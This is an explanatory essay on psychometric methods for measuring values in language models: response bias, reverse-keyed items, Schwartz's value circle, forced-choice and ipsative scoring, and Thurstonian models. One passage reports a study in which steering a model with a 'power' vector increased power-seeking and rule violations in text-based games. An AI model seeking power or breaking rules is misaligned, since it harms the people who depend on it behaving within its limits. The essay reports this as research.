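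This is good evidence against a simple left–right line, but Russell and Carroll's objection about moods applies here too. They showed that routine factor analysis of one-ended ratings can split a truly bipolar dimension into two that look independent, and acquiescence biases results in the same direction. Later research still suggests that the line is too simple, but for a different reason. A 2014 study by Feldman and Johnston, described in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, found that separate social and economic dimensions explained policy preferences better than one dimension did in nationally representative American data. A need for firm answers was associated with conservative views on social questions but liberal views on economic ones. Averaging people's social and economic views into a single position would hide both relationships.

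### What the middle of the scale conceals

The difference between one dimension and two is clearest at the midpoint. Suppose a respondent rates honesty (h) and kindness (k) separately, each from 1 to 7, and also marks a bipolar scale from 1 (honesty much more important) to 7 (kindness much more important). If the mark reflects only the difference between the two ratings, it will be 4 + (k − h)/2.

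| Honesty | Kindness | Mark on the bipolar scale | Attitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | Ambivalence: both matter a lot |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Indifference: neither matters much |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | A lean to honesty, with both important |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | A lean to honesty, with neither important |

Cacioppo and colleagues point out that ambivalence and indifference are very different states that lead to the same middling response. The last two rows show that this ambiguity also occurs away from the midpoint. Every mark on the scale except the two extremes could come from several pairs of ratings.

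The distinction affects how a model would behave. Asked about the poem, an ambivalent model, with ratings of 6 and 6, should try hard to find a reply that is both truthful and gentle. An indifferent model, with ratings of 2 and 2, might choose its reply on some other basis, such as keeping the answer short. We could therefore tell the two apart without ratings by setting honesty and kindness each against brevity. If brevity matters moderately to both models, the ambivalent one should choose honesty and kindness over brevity, and the indifferent one should choose brevity. Chiu and colleagues' paired questions already allow this kind of comparison.

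A model can also get a middling score for reasons unrelated to either attitude, such as choosing the same answer letter even after a researcher swaps the options.

The obvious remedy is to ask for separate ratings of the two ends alongside the bipolar scale. This works reasonably well for people, but the most serious evidence so far against giving questionnaires of this kind to language models counts against it.

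### What 56 models did with reversed statements

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), Meyer, Garcia and Wulff found that models tend to agree with both a statement and its opposite. They tested 56 models, 46 open-source and ten proprietary, the latter including Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok models. Five of the 29 instruments they used were the scales of a 300-item inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits. The other 24 measured willingness to take risks, through either questionnaires or tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

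Their method depends on reverse-keyed items. "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism, because agreeing raises the score, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Meyer and colleagues describe each answer as the sum of three parts: the trait θ, which pushes forward and reverse items in opposite directions, a response bias b, which pushes both the same way, and noise. Leaving out the noise, and with m as the midpoint of the scale, the averages are

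forward items = θ + b
reverse items = 2m − θ + b

A respondent with a trait score of 4 on a five-point scale and a bias of +0.5 towards high numbers will average 4.5 on forward items and 2.5 on reverse items. Adding half the difference between these averages to the midpoint of 3 recovers the trait score of 4. Subtracting the midpoint from half their sum recovers the bias of 0.5.

The same reasoning gives a test for a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages will have low reverse averages, so the two will correlate negatively, whereas differences mainly in bias will produce a positive correlation. The correlation was negative in a sample of 20,993 people and positive in models, ranging from +0.61 to +0.81. These figures come from the personality inventory alone, not all 29 instruments.

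Meyer and colleagues also report that bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, against 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. In their framework the bias share is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the forward–reverse correlation, so these shares are not separate evidence from the correlations. For example, the models' correlation of +0.61 for agreeableness gives a bias share of about 81 per cent, and people's correlation of −0.82 for neuroticism gives 9 per cent.

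The shares also describe differences between models, not the make-up of any one model's answers, so a high bias share alone doesn't show that models have no traits. If every developer had trained its models to be equally and strongly agreeable, trait differences would be tiny and the bias share would be high, even though the models really were agreeable. The data don't fit that explanation well, because most models' estimated traits sat near the midpoint of the scale on all five dimensions.

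The result holds up under several checks. The correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74 after excluding five models that gave the same number to every item. Larger open-source models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about double on openness and extraversion. Because there were only ten proprietary models, Meyer and colleagues treat the forward–reverse correlations for those models as descriptive.

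Some models leaned towards the low end of the scale and others towards the high end, so the bias is not plain acquiescence. It was also fairly stable within each model, which makes it easy to mistake for character. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha, the standard index of internal consistency, reached 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. That consistency vanished on balanced instruments. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 in models, compared with −0.41 in people. A value survey made up entirely of statements such as "It is important to be honest" could therefore look highly reliable merely because each model leans towards one end of the scale.

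### Ratings, forced choices and bipolar scales

Response bias directly distorts separate ratings of values. Suppose a model's rating of honesty is h + b and its rating of kindness is k + b, where h and k are how much it values each and b is the bias. Subtracting one rating from the other cancels the bias, so the order of the two values may survive. The bias remains in the sum, which researchers need to distinguish ambivalence from indifference. Ratings of 6 and 6 could come from a model that values both honesty and kindness or from one that tends to give high numbers. Subtraction also fails when a model answers 7 to everything, because there is no difference left to measure.

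The bias would also spoil any attempt to test whether two values are opposites by correlating models' ratings of them. Suppose honesty and kindness were perfect opposites across models, and bias made up 85 per cent of the variation in ratings, roughly as it did for personality. The two ratings would then behave like forward and reverse items and correlate at +0.70. Researchers would conclude that honest models tend to be kind, when they actually tend to be unkind.

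A forced choice has no statement to agree with and no high number to prefer, so it avoids this problem, but a model may still favour a label or a position. Meyer and colleagues included tasks in which the risky option was sometimes A and sometimes B, and found that consistency collapsed there too. They conclude that behavioural tasks are "no refuge". That general warning holds, but one of these tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the risky option changed position when the gamble switched between gains and losses. A model that avoided risk for gains and sought it for losses, as people often do, would have picked the same letter throughout even if it had no preference for that letter.

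It is still unclear whether a bias towards high numbers distorts answers on bipolar scales, which have a different value at each end. Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk, not values, and none of their main results concerns such scales. A model that favours high numbers would presumably lean towards whichever value sits at 7. If so, a researcher can cancel the bias by asking every question twice with the ends swapped, then taking half the difference between the two marks as the lean towards one value. This method doesn't require writing reversed statements. Meyer and colleagues suggest something similar for ordinary questionnaires, reversing the response scale on half of the items, but nobody has yet tested it. They did try reversing the scale on every item, but the problem remained because the bias still pushed all the items the same way.

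Swapping the ends would make a bipolar scale a fairer measure of priority, but both versions would still place honesty opposite kindness. To test whether models treat the two as opposites, a researcher would have to measure each value separately, using both forward and reversed statements. For honesty, these could be "It is important to be honest" and "A comforting lie does no harm". The researcher would then have to remove any bias toward agreeing before comparing the two values.

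## Does the circle of human values hold for language models?

When language models fill in a value questionnaire without further instructions, their answers mostly do not form the circle that psychologists find in people. The circle does appear when a researcher tells the model which value to emphasise, and traces of it appear in models' internal representations of words and values. Models have evidently learned how human values relate to one another, but there is much less evidence that their own priorities follow the same pattern.

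### Ten values in a ring

Schwartz identifies ten values that people in all cultures recognise. The table lists them in their order around the circle, so the last one, security, is next to the first, power.

| Value | Group | Someone who holds it strongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Self-enhancement | wants to be rich and in charge |
| Achievement | Self-enhancement | wants to succeed and impress people |
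| Hedonism | Openness to change | takes every chance to have fun |
| Stimulation | Openness to change | looks for adventure and risk |
| Self-direction | Openness to change | makes their own decisions |
| Universalism | Self-transcendence | wants justice for everybody, strangers included |
| Benevolence | Self-transcendence | helps the people around them |
| Tradition | Conservation | does what their religion requires |
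| Conformity | Conservation | follows rules even when nobody is watching |
| Security | Conservation | avoids anything dangerous |

Openness to change lies opposite conservation, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. The theory explains this arrangement by which values people can pursue together. Someone who avoids risks for the sake of security misses new experiences, which are part of stimulation, whereas one trip abroad can serve both stimulation and self-direction. Schwartz considers the conflicts between the opposed groups universal, and he considers some conflicts between single values, such as power against universalism or tradition against hedonism, nearly universal.

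The descriptions in the table paraphrase items from Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each item is a short portrait of a person's goals, and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". An earlier Schwartz questionnaire had people rate abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. The portraits are more concrete, so they also suit people with little schooling. The PVQ comes in versions with 21, 40 and 57 portraits. The longest, the PVQ-RR, follows a 2012 revision of the theory that splits the ten values into 19 narrower ones, and has three portraits for each.

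None of these portraits involves a trade-off, since a respondent can claim to be very much like both the adventurer and the person who avoids danger. The opposition between the two appears only in the analysis.

### How ratings become a map

Researchers first collect ratings from many people and average each person's ratings for each value. They usually then subtract the person's overall mean, to correct for some people rating everything higher than others do. Next they correlate each pair of values across people. Finally, they use multidimensional scaling (MDS) to plot the values as points on a plane, with strongly correlated values close together.

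One way to convert a correlation r into a distance is

d = √(2(1 − r))

Suppose tradition and conformity correlate at +0.5, and stimulation correlates at −0.4 with each of them. Tradition and conformity should then lie 1.0 apart on the map, with stimulation about 1.67 from both. Three points always fit on a plane, but ten usually don't fit exactly, so the program adjusts their positions to match the required distances as closely as possible. A number called stress measures the remaining mismatch and is 0 for a perfect map. The procedure doesn't force the points into a ring, so they could also form two clumps or a shapeless cloud.

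Studies of values generally use ordinal MDS, which considers only the order of the correlations. Two values can therefore sit on opposite sides of the circle because they correlate less than other pairs do, even if people who care about one are no less likely to care about the other. Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019), in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz's …*, analysed a survey of 3,272 residents of Mannheim, Germany. Before they subtracted each person's mean, 90 per cent of the correlations between PVQ items were positive, and the lowest was only −0.20. Subtracting the mean lowers correlations by arithmetic alone, though it barely changed the map in a second questionnaire that the same residents filled in.

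The circle is well established in people. In *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), Schwartz reports support for the theory from 82 countries. He finds that individuals differ widely in their priorities, but the averages of most groups follow a similar order.

### A circle or separate dimensions?

If values form a circle, nobody should be able to pursue all of them strongly at once. The sociologist Helmut Klages instead described values as a few largely independent dimensions (security and convention, creativity and engagement, and hedonism and materialism), so a person can score high on all of them. He called people who combine the old values of duty with the new ones of self-realisation "active realists", and they are often the most common type in surveys.

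Borg and colleagues could compare the two accounts because the second questionnaire came from Klages's tradition. Each account fitted the data well when tested with its own method. Factor analysis, the method Klages used, found the three dimensions in the PVQ ratings, although the usual criteria indicated four or five factors. With four, the factors matched Schwartz's four groups. The results for the other questionnaire were less stable. MDS found nearly the same circle in both questionnaires, with stress of 0.029 for the PVQ and 0.079 for the other. The values from both still formed an almost perfect ring when placed on one map, though religion fitted worst. Borg and colleagues conclude that the circle describes both sets of data better.

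This is a fair conclusion about how priorities are arranged, but it doesn't refute the active realists. They differ from other people in rating nearly everything highly, and subtracting each person's mean removes that difference. Borg and colleagues accept that a person can rate opposed values highly, in which case their adjusted ratings would all be similar. The circle describes which values someone rates above their own average, while Klages's dimensions describe how highly they rate each one. In people, the average is informative too. Borg and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with higher averages were more optimistic and had a clearer sense of direction. The average is harder to interpret in language models because Meyer and colleagues traced much of it to response bias.

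### What the circle implies about one respondent

A negative correlation between two values across people doesn't show that any of them gives up one value for the other. Suppose half of a sample rates security 6 and stimulation 5, and the other half does the reverse. The correlation is −1, yet everyone rates both values highly, and perhaps no one has ever had to choose between them.

Borg and colleagues partly close this gap with a method called unfolding, which places people on the map along with the values. The closer a person is to a value, the higher they rated it relative to their other values. Most respondents fitted the map well, and someone near stimulation tended to be far from security, as the circle predicts. Borg and colleagues consider this the ultimate test of the theory because it concerns individuals. It shows that most people's profiles have the expected shape, but each person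 answered only once, so it can't show that someone who comes to value stimulation more will value security less.

A further difficulty is that the calculation needs answers from many respondents, and a language model is only one. If it gives identical answers every time, there are no correlations to compute. Researchers have instead run one model many times, had it play many characters, or compared many models. Repeated runs mostly measure randomness in the model's answers, and playing characters measures its skill at imitation. Only comparing different models resembles surveying different people.

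### One model, many runs

In the first large test, *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (2024), Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues gave the 57 portraits to six models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Each model answered the questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The researchers made an MDS map from each set of answers, rotated it to match a map based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups, and added up the squared distances that remained. This sum, the misfit, would be 0 if the maps were identical.

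| Prompt | Added instruction | Misfit to the human map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | None | 0.42–0.92 |
| Demographic | Answer as someone of a given age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Names | Answer as someone with a given title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Generated persona | Answer as a character that the model has just invented | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value Anchor | Answer as a person with one given value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" | 0.10–0.23 |

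Only the Value Anchor prompt produced something close to the human circle in every model. The models reproduced the average human order of the values much more easily. Under many of the prompts, their order correlated with the human order at above 0.8, with benevolence near the top and power at the bottom. A model can therefore match the typical human ranking without reproducing how human values vary together.

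Rozen and colleagues also worked out why anchoring succeeds. A model that answered as someone devoted to one value also gave high scores to its neighbours on the circle and low scores to the values across from it. Averaged over all anchors, the scores rose and fell around the circle roughly like a sine wave. This is enough to produce the whole map. Give each value an angle θ on the circle, and suppose that anchoring on value a gives value j a score of cos(θj − θa). If the anchors are spread evenly, the correlation between values j and k across runs is

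correlation = cos(θj − θk)

This measure is 1 for values at the same point on the circle, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. The runs differed because of the anchors on the researchers' list, and the model filled in what a person with each anchor would probably think about everything else.

The circle was missing under the basic prompt, which is the one that bears on the model's own values. Rozen and colleagues conclude that the models can't be treated as individuals with coherent priorities, partly because a model sometimes gave inconsistent answers to differently worded portraits of the same value. The maps that failed to show the circle are weaker evidence, because answers to the basic prompt often hardly varied between runs. In one case some values didn't vary at all, so their correlations couldn't be computed.

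In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) found a different fault, which is that the models' answers to different questions were too strongly correlated. He gave four small open models 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey. People's answers to some of these questions are correlated too. For instance, people who want a larger role for religion may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated all such correlations across people in each of six countries and across runs of each model, then measured how far apart these sets of correlations were. This distance, which he calls the self-correlation distance, was 0.64 to 0.95 between any two countries and 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people.

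Libovický's test shows that a model can match people on every question taken separately and still combine the answers in ways that people don't. When Mistral reasoned before answering, it came closest of the models to the average American answers, about as close as some other Western countries. Yet its self-correlation distance was 1.62, and its answers were much more strongly correlated overall than people's. One likely reason is that each model answered all the questions in a single conversation, where every answer could influence the next. The test doesn't concern the circle directly, since the World Values Survey isn't built around it.

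### Forcing a complete ranking

Ratings let a model agree with everything. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) removed that option with a Q-sort, a task in which people sort statements into columns of fixed size. The researchers wrote 140 moral statements to cover Schwartz's 19 values. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted the statements into nine columns by priority, with 8 statements in the highest column and 8 in the lowest. Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, and a program then divided each ranking into the same nine columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 240 sorts.

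The human sorts fell into three viewpoints, which the researchers named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability. The researchers used each statement's positions in the three viewpoints as its coordinates, then compared the resulting arrangement with one derived from each model's runs. The match was weak. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best score was 0.37 for the overall arrangement (GPT-5.1) and 0.18 for the distances between statements (DeepSeek-V3). Two Qwen models and, at temperature 0, Gemini 3 Flash Preview varied too little between runs for any comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always gave the same ranking, but its arrangement had almost nothing in common with the human one.

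These poor scores come from an uneven comparison. The human arrangement reflects disagreements among 35 different people, while each model's arrangement reflects small differences among ten attempts by the same model. There is no obvious reason for the two arrangements to be similar, even if a model's priorities were perfectly human. Zheng and colleagues ran a simpler and more informative check, correlating each model's average ranking with the human viewpoint it resembled most. The median correlation was only 0.14. Either the models' priorities among these statements differed from people's, or ranking 140 statements at once was too hard for them to do well. In either case, the study can't settle whether the circle holds, because it compared the models with three human viewpoints rather than with Schwartz's circle.

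### Many models, free text

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the design of a human survey by treating 17 models as 17 respondents. It measured each model's values with a standard questionnaire, with the existing benchmark ValueBench, and with its own method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, which scores free text.

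The method first uses a language model to break a text into short statements that reveal a value, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." A second model, ValueLlama, then judges whether each statement is relevant to a value. If it is, the statement's score is the probability that it supports the value minus the probability that it opposes it. Averaging the scores gives the author's profile.

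The questionnaire and ValueBench produced almost entirely positive correlations between the ten values, as one would expect if some models agree more than others. Subtracting each model's mean did not reveal the circle. With free text, neighbouring values tended to correlate positively and opposed ones negatively, much as the theory predicts.

This is the best evidence so far that differences between models follow the circle, but it has a serious problem. Ye and colleagues suggest that their method may have done better partly because ValueLlama had learned how values relate and its scores reflected this. If ValueLlama tends to score a statement in favour of adventure as one against security, the circle will appear in the scores whatever the models value. The sample is also small. With 17 models, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.25 when the true correlation is zero.

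Ye and colleagues also applied the method to 791 human blogs and compared its scores with those from an established method that counts value-related words. For the same group of values, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. But the free-text scores predicted models' relative safety with 86 per cent accuracy, against 57 per cent for the questionnaire, so they probably contain some real information about the models. The prompts used to produce those scores came from the same collection as the safety test, which must have helped.

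### The circle inside models

In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) looked for the circle without asking a model about its values. They computed an embedding for each of the 57 PVQ portraits. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They then checked whether portraits of opposed values had opposed embeddings.

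At first, negative correlations were missing because all the portraits are short English sentences about what matters to someone, which made their embeddings similar. Negative correlations appeared after Pellert and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of all 57 portraits from each one, a method they call SQuID. They treat each position in the embeddings as a person who has rated all the portraits, so SQuID is equivalent to subtracting each person's mean from their ratings.

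With the best of five embedding models, the similarities between the 19 values correlated at 0.74 with those in human data, explaining 55 per cent of the variation. The MDS map was roughly circular and fairly close to the human one. The other four models did worse, some much worse. The PVQ and a large literature about it are on the internet, so memorisation may have contributed to the match, though Pellert and colleagues doubt that it matters much.

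Much of the circle is apparently already present in the language people use to describe values. The embeddings of "It is important to him to look for adventures" and "It is important to him to avoid danger" point in different directions, whether or not anyone agrees with either statement. No model answered a questionnaire here, and the embeddings don't measure whether any value is important.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, went further and examined what happens inside models as they write. They collected replies to 26,334 user queries and had GPT-4o-mini label whether each reply expressed a given Schwartz value. For each value, they took the model's average internal activity over the replies that expressed it and subtracted the average over those that didn't. The difference is a value vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that goes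 with expressing that value. They made one vector from ordinary replies and another from replies under an instruction to prioritise the value, then extracted the direction the two had in common.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the main model in the study, a two-dimensional map of the ten common directions captured 72.5 per cent of the variation between them. The values clustered into Schwartz's four groups, and at that level they fit the theoretical circle well (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7). The differences between the two kinds of vector showed no circle. Some of the circular pattern in the common directions could come from the labels, because a reply that GPT-4o-mini labels as both benevolent and universalist makes those two vectors more alike.

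These directions also affect behaviour. When Han and colleagues added a value's vector to the model's activity, the model's score for that value on the English PVQ rose by an average of 1.9 points with vectors from ordinary replies and 2.4 points with vectors from instructed replies. On a benchmark of text-based games, adding the power vector increased power-seeking and rule violations, and adding the benevolence vector reduced both. So the model uses these representations when it acts, which the embedding study could not show.

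### Knowing the circle and having it

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and knowing which attitudes tend to go together in people helps them predict it. It would be surprising if they had not learned the circle. A novelist needs the same knowledge to write both a convincing daredevil and a convincing worrier, but either character is poor evidence of the novelist's own attitude to risk.

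The claim that a model's values form a circle concerns its priorities when nobody has assigned it a character. If the claim is true, making a model care more about stimulation should make it care less about security, and should affect self-direction much less or even raise it. Adding value vectors is a natural way to test this. The results on power and benevolence in the games give the claim some support, but a proper test would measure all ten values after each intervention and use a scoring method that doesn't rely on knowledge of the circle. Researchers could also train copies of a model to favour single values and measure how the other values change.

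Language models might not fit the circle even if people do, for two reasons. First, the theory relies on a person having one life and limited time, so an evening spent on adventure can't be spent on safety. A chatbot can advise one user to go climbing and the next to buy insurance, and neither piece of advice limits the other. Second, developers train models towards a mixture of values that may not follow the circle. A model could plausibly learn both to encourage independent thinking and to obey rules strictly, although self-direction and conformity are opposites on Schwartz's circle.

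### Choosing pairs from opposite sides

Some surveys are built on conflicts drawn from the circle. CFProbe, for example, tests models on dilemmas between opposed values. This is a reasonable way to find conflicts that many people will recognise, and models often advise people who face them. If a model chooses security over stimulation in a wide range of these dilemmas, it prioritises security over stimulation, whether or not the circle holds for the model.

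Concluding that the model cares little about stimulation would be a mistake, because the circle of values gives hardly any support for that inference in models and only modest support in people.

Picking only opposite values also leaves out many conflicts that matter. In the Reddit dilemmas that Chen and colleagues studied, models usually chose growth over benevolence, yet openness to change and benevolence are in neighbouring groups on the circle. Loyalty to a friend can conflict with fairness to strangers, although benevolence and universalism are next to each other. The conflict between honesty and kindness in responding to the user's weak wedding poem may not appear on the circle at all. The 19-value version of the theory divides benevolence into being trustworthy and caring for others, so this conflict probably falls within one of the original ten values.

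## What does forcing a choice gain over ratings, and what does it lose?

Forcing a choice stops respondents from endorsing everything, and it makes faking harder if the options look equally good. But it hides how strongly a respondent holds each value. A model that cares a lot about both honesty and kindness can make the same choices as one that cares little about either. Statistical methods can recover some of this information, but they work best on questions whose answers are easiest to fake.

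### What a forced choice prevents

When people rate statements one at a time, some agree with nearly everything, some avoid the ends of the scale and some use only the ends. Making them choose between two statements prevents these habits. In *Personality Assessment, Forced-Choice*, Brown concludes that the format removes any bias that applies equally to all the statements. It also reduces halo effects, as when a manager who likes an employee gives them high marks for everything. In *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012) cite a study in which managers chose between descriptions of their staff instead of rating them. The correlations with related personal attributes rose by as much as half.

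Socially desirable responding means choosing the answer that makes a good impression instead of the accurate one. It is harder to prevent because it affects some statements more than others. A job applicant who has to choose between "I pay attention to details" and "I change my mood a lot" knows which one an employer wants to hear. Test developers therefore try to pair statements that look equally good.

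Brown found the evidence inconclusive on whether forced choice reduces faking. Studies pointed both ways and differed in their questionnaires, settings and scoring. *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, 2020) cites a later meta-analysis, by Cao and Drasgow (2019), as showing that forced choice can drastically reduce faking.

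### Ranking or rating values

The concept of a value also gives a reason to ask for comparisons. The psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as a belief that one way of acting or living is preferable to its opposite, and his Value Survey had people rank values. Merk, Schlotz and Falter (2017) similarly argue in *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* that people use values to weigh alternatives, so a questionnaire should make them weigh alternatives too.

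Schwartz preferred ratings, for reasons that Lee, Soutar and Louviere summarise in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*. Ratings are easier for respondents, work with longer lists and have better statistical properties. They also let people reject a value outright, whereas a value ranked last may still matter to the respondent. Schwartz's early questionnaire combined choices with ratings. Respondents first picked their most important value and the one they most opposed, then rated the other 55 from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance).

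Ratings can separate values poorly because people tend to rate most of them highly. Lee and colleagues gave Schwartz's questionnaire to 202 Australians, and four of the ten values had the same average, 4.36. Another 404 people picked the most and least important values from each of a series of short lists. Their scores were more spread out, and their questionnaire took 12 minutes less on average. In both groups, benevolence was the most important value overall and power was the least important.

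Lee and colleagues also asked people how often they did twenty things, two for each of the ten values. Of the 200 possible correlations between values and behaviours, 111 were significant when values were measured with raw ratings, but 86 of these linked a value to a behaviour that belonged to a different value. Adjusting for each person's average rating reduced these mismatches to 20, while the most–least choices produced 28. A simple correction to the ratings therefore removed most of the advantage of choices.

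Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared rankings and ratings in the 1980 US General Social Survey. The two methods put the values in a similar order for the sample as a whole, but produced different correlations between values across individuals. Researchers who only want an average order can probably use either method. Those who want to know whether people who value honesty more also value kindness more have to consider how the method affects the correlation.

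Later studies have not settled the dispute. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, presented evidence that ratings are more valid. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025), which uses liberal democracy as its example, reports that graded comparisons between pairs of values took longer than ratings but had higher reliability and construct validity. The paper acknowledges that giving every value the same rating can be a valid answer. A respondent may think that all of them matter equally, and a ranking would force them to invent differences.

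### Different strengths, identical choices

Suppose two language models hold honesty, kindness and loyalty with the strengths below, and each always chooses the stronger value in a pair. A value gets one point for each win.

| | Honesty | Kindness | Loyalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, strength | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Model B, strength | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Model A, wins | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
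| Model B, wins | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Model A holds every value more strongly than model B, but their forced-choice scores are identical. These scores are ipsative, meaning that one value can gain points only at another's expense, because three pairs always produce three points in total. Normative scores would show the difference by placing both models on a common scale. A bipolar scale, which measures how strongly a model prefers one value to another, would not show it, because the gaps between values are the same in both models.

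Ipsative scores can even reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model C has strengths of 5 for honesty, 6 for kindness and 7 for loyalty. Model C never chooses honesty over the other two, so it scores 0 for honesty while model B scores 2, even though honesty is stronger in model C. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares give a human example from Hicks: a group of scientists may score low on aesthetic values just because their theoretical values are so high, so the low score doesn't show that they care less about beauty than other people do.

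### What a fixed total does to the statistics

A fixed total also pushes the scores towards negative correlations with one another. Suppose a survey covers k values, the scores for each value have the same variance σ² across respondents, and r̄ is the average correlation between two values. Because the total never varies, its variance is zero:

0 = kσ² + k(k − 1)r̄σ²

The first term adds up the variances of the k scores. The second adds up their covariances, counting each pair of values twice. Solving for r̄ gives

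r̄ = −1 / (k − 1)

The average correlation is therefore −1 for two values, −0.5 for three, −0.11 for ten and −0.03 for thirty, whatever the values are. If a survey only pits honesty against kindness, a model that scores higher on one must score lower on the other. The winning rates that Chen and colleagues computed for four values in Reddit dilemmas always add up to 2, so across a large sample of models they would correlate at about −0.33 on average, even if models that cared more about one value tended to care more about all of them.

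Any one ipsative score can be worked out from the rest, so the standard maximum-likelihood method of factor analysis can't run. A simpler method, principal component analysis, can run but tends to put traits at opposite ends of the same component. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares show this with a workplace questionnaire in which 610 people rated 128 statements and also picked the most and least accurate from each block of four. The ratings produced separate components for dominance and agreeableness. Ipsative scores from the choices produced a single component with drive at one end and agreeableness at the other.

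Ipsative scoring also distorts correlations with outside measures. Because ipsative scores have a constant total, their covariances with any other measure must add up to zero. Suppose a survey scores models on honesty, kindness and loyalty, and models that care more about any of these are more likely to admit mistakes. Ipsative scores could not show all three relationships, because any positive covariance has to be balanced by a negative one. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares saw this in a second sample of 219 call-centre workers. Every trait that significantly predicted a worker's bonus did so positively when they used ratings, but flexibility (−0.21) and persuasiveness (−0.14) appeared to be drawbacks when they used ipsative scores.

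Forced choice also makes reliability hard to estimate. Cronbach's alpha assumes that someone high in a trait will score high on each statement about it. But a perfectly consistent respondent may choose a statement about honesty over a weak alternative in one block and reject one for a strong alternative in the next. In the workplace questionnaire, the median alpha was 0.84 for ratings and 0.72 for ipsative scores. Researchers disagree about whether alpha overstates or understates the reliability of ipsative scores.

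### Mean-centring

Researchers who use ratings often make them ipsative on purpose. Studies of Schwartz's circle usually do this by subtracting each respondent's average rating from each of their ratings. This is called mean-centring, and it makes each respondent's scores add up to zero. After mean-centring, Models A and B would both have scores of 1, 0 and −1.

How much this changes the scores depends on how the original ratings were related. If k ratings have equal variances and all correlate at ρ with one another, a value's score after centring correlates with its original rating at

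√((k − 1)(1 − ρ) / k)

For twelve unrelated ratings this is 0.96, so centring does little harm. If the ratings correlate at 0.3, it falls to 0.80. Schulte and colleagues describe a simulation that gave almost the same figures, 0.96 and 0.81. For two values, the expression reduces to the earlier formula for an axis between them.

Centring would change language models' ratings much more if, as seems likely, some models give higher ratings than others across the board. With ten values whose ratings correlate at 0.8, the centred scores would correlate with the originals at only 0.42. That might be an improvement, because Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that much of what the ratings share is response bias. But if some developers have trained their models to hold every value more strongly, centring would remove that difference too. With ratings, researchers can compare results before and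 after centring, but they can't do this with forced choices, which never record the average.

### How Thurstonian scoring tries to recover the level

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares argue that the fault lies in the scoring, which treats a win over one rival as if it were an absolute rating. Their alternative builds on an idea that Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Each statement has a utility for the respondent, meaning how well it describes them or how much it appeals to them, and the respondent picks the statement with the higher utility. The utility of statement i is

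utility = μi + λi·ηa + εi

Here μi is the statement's average appeal, and ηa is the respondent's standing on trait a, which the statement measures. The loading, λi, determines how strongly the trait affects the utility, and εi is noise with variance ψi². For statement j, which measures trait b, the same quantities are μj, λj, ηb and ψj². The probability that the respondent picks i over j is then

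P(i over j) = Φ((μi − μj + λi·ηa − λj·ηb) / √(ψi² + ψj²))

where Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. Software estimates the properties of the statements from many respondents' choices. It then looks for the combination of traits that best explains each respondent's choices, given how traits are distributed in the population.

The loadings determine whether this can recover a respondent's level. Suppose model A is 2 standard deviations above the average model on honesty and 1 above on kindness, while model B is average on honesty and 1 below on kindness. Both are 1 standard deviation higher on honesty than on kindness. The table shows how likely each model is to pick the honesty statement if the two statements have equal average appeal and each utility has a total variance of 1.

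| Loadings (honesty, kindness) | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 and −0.8 | over 0.99 | 0.17 |

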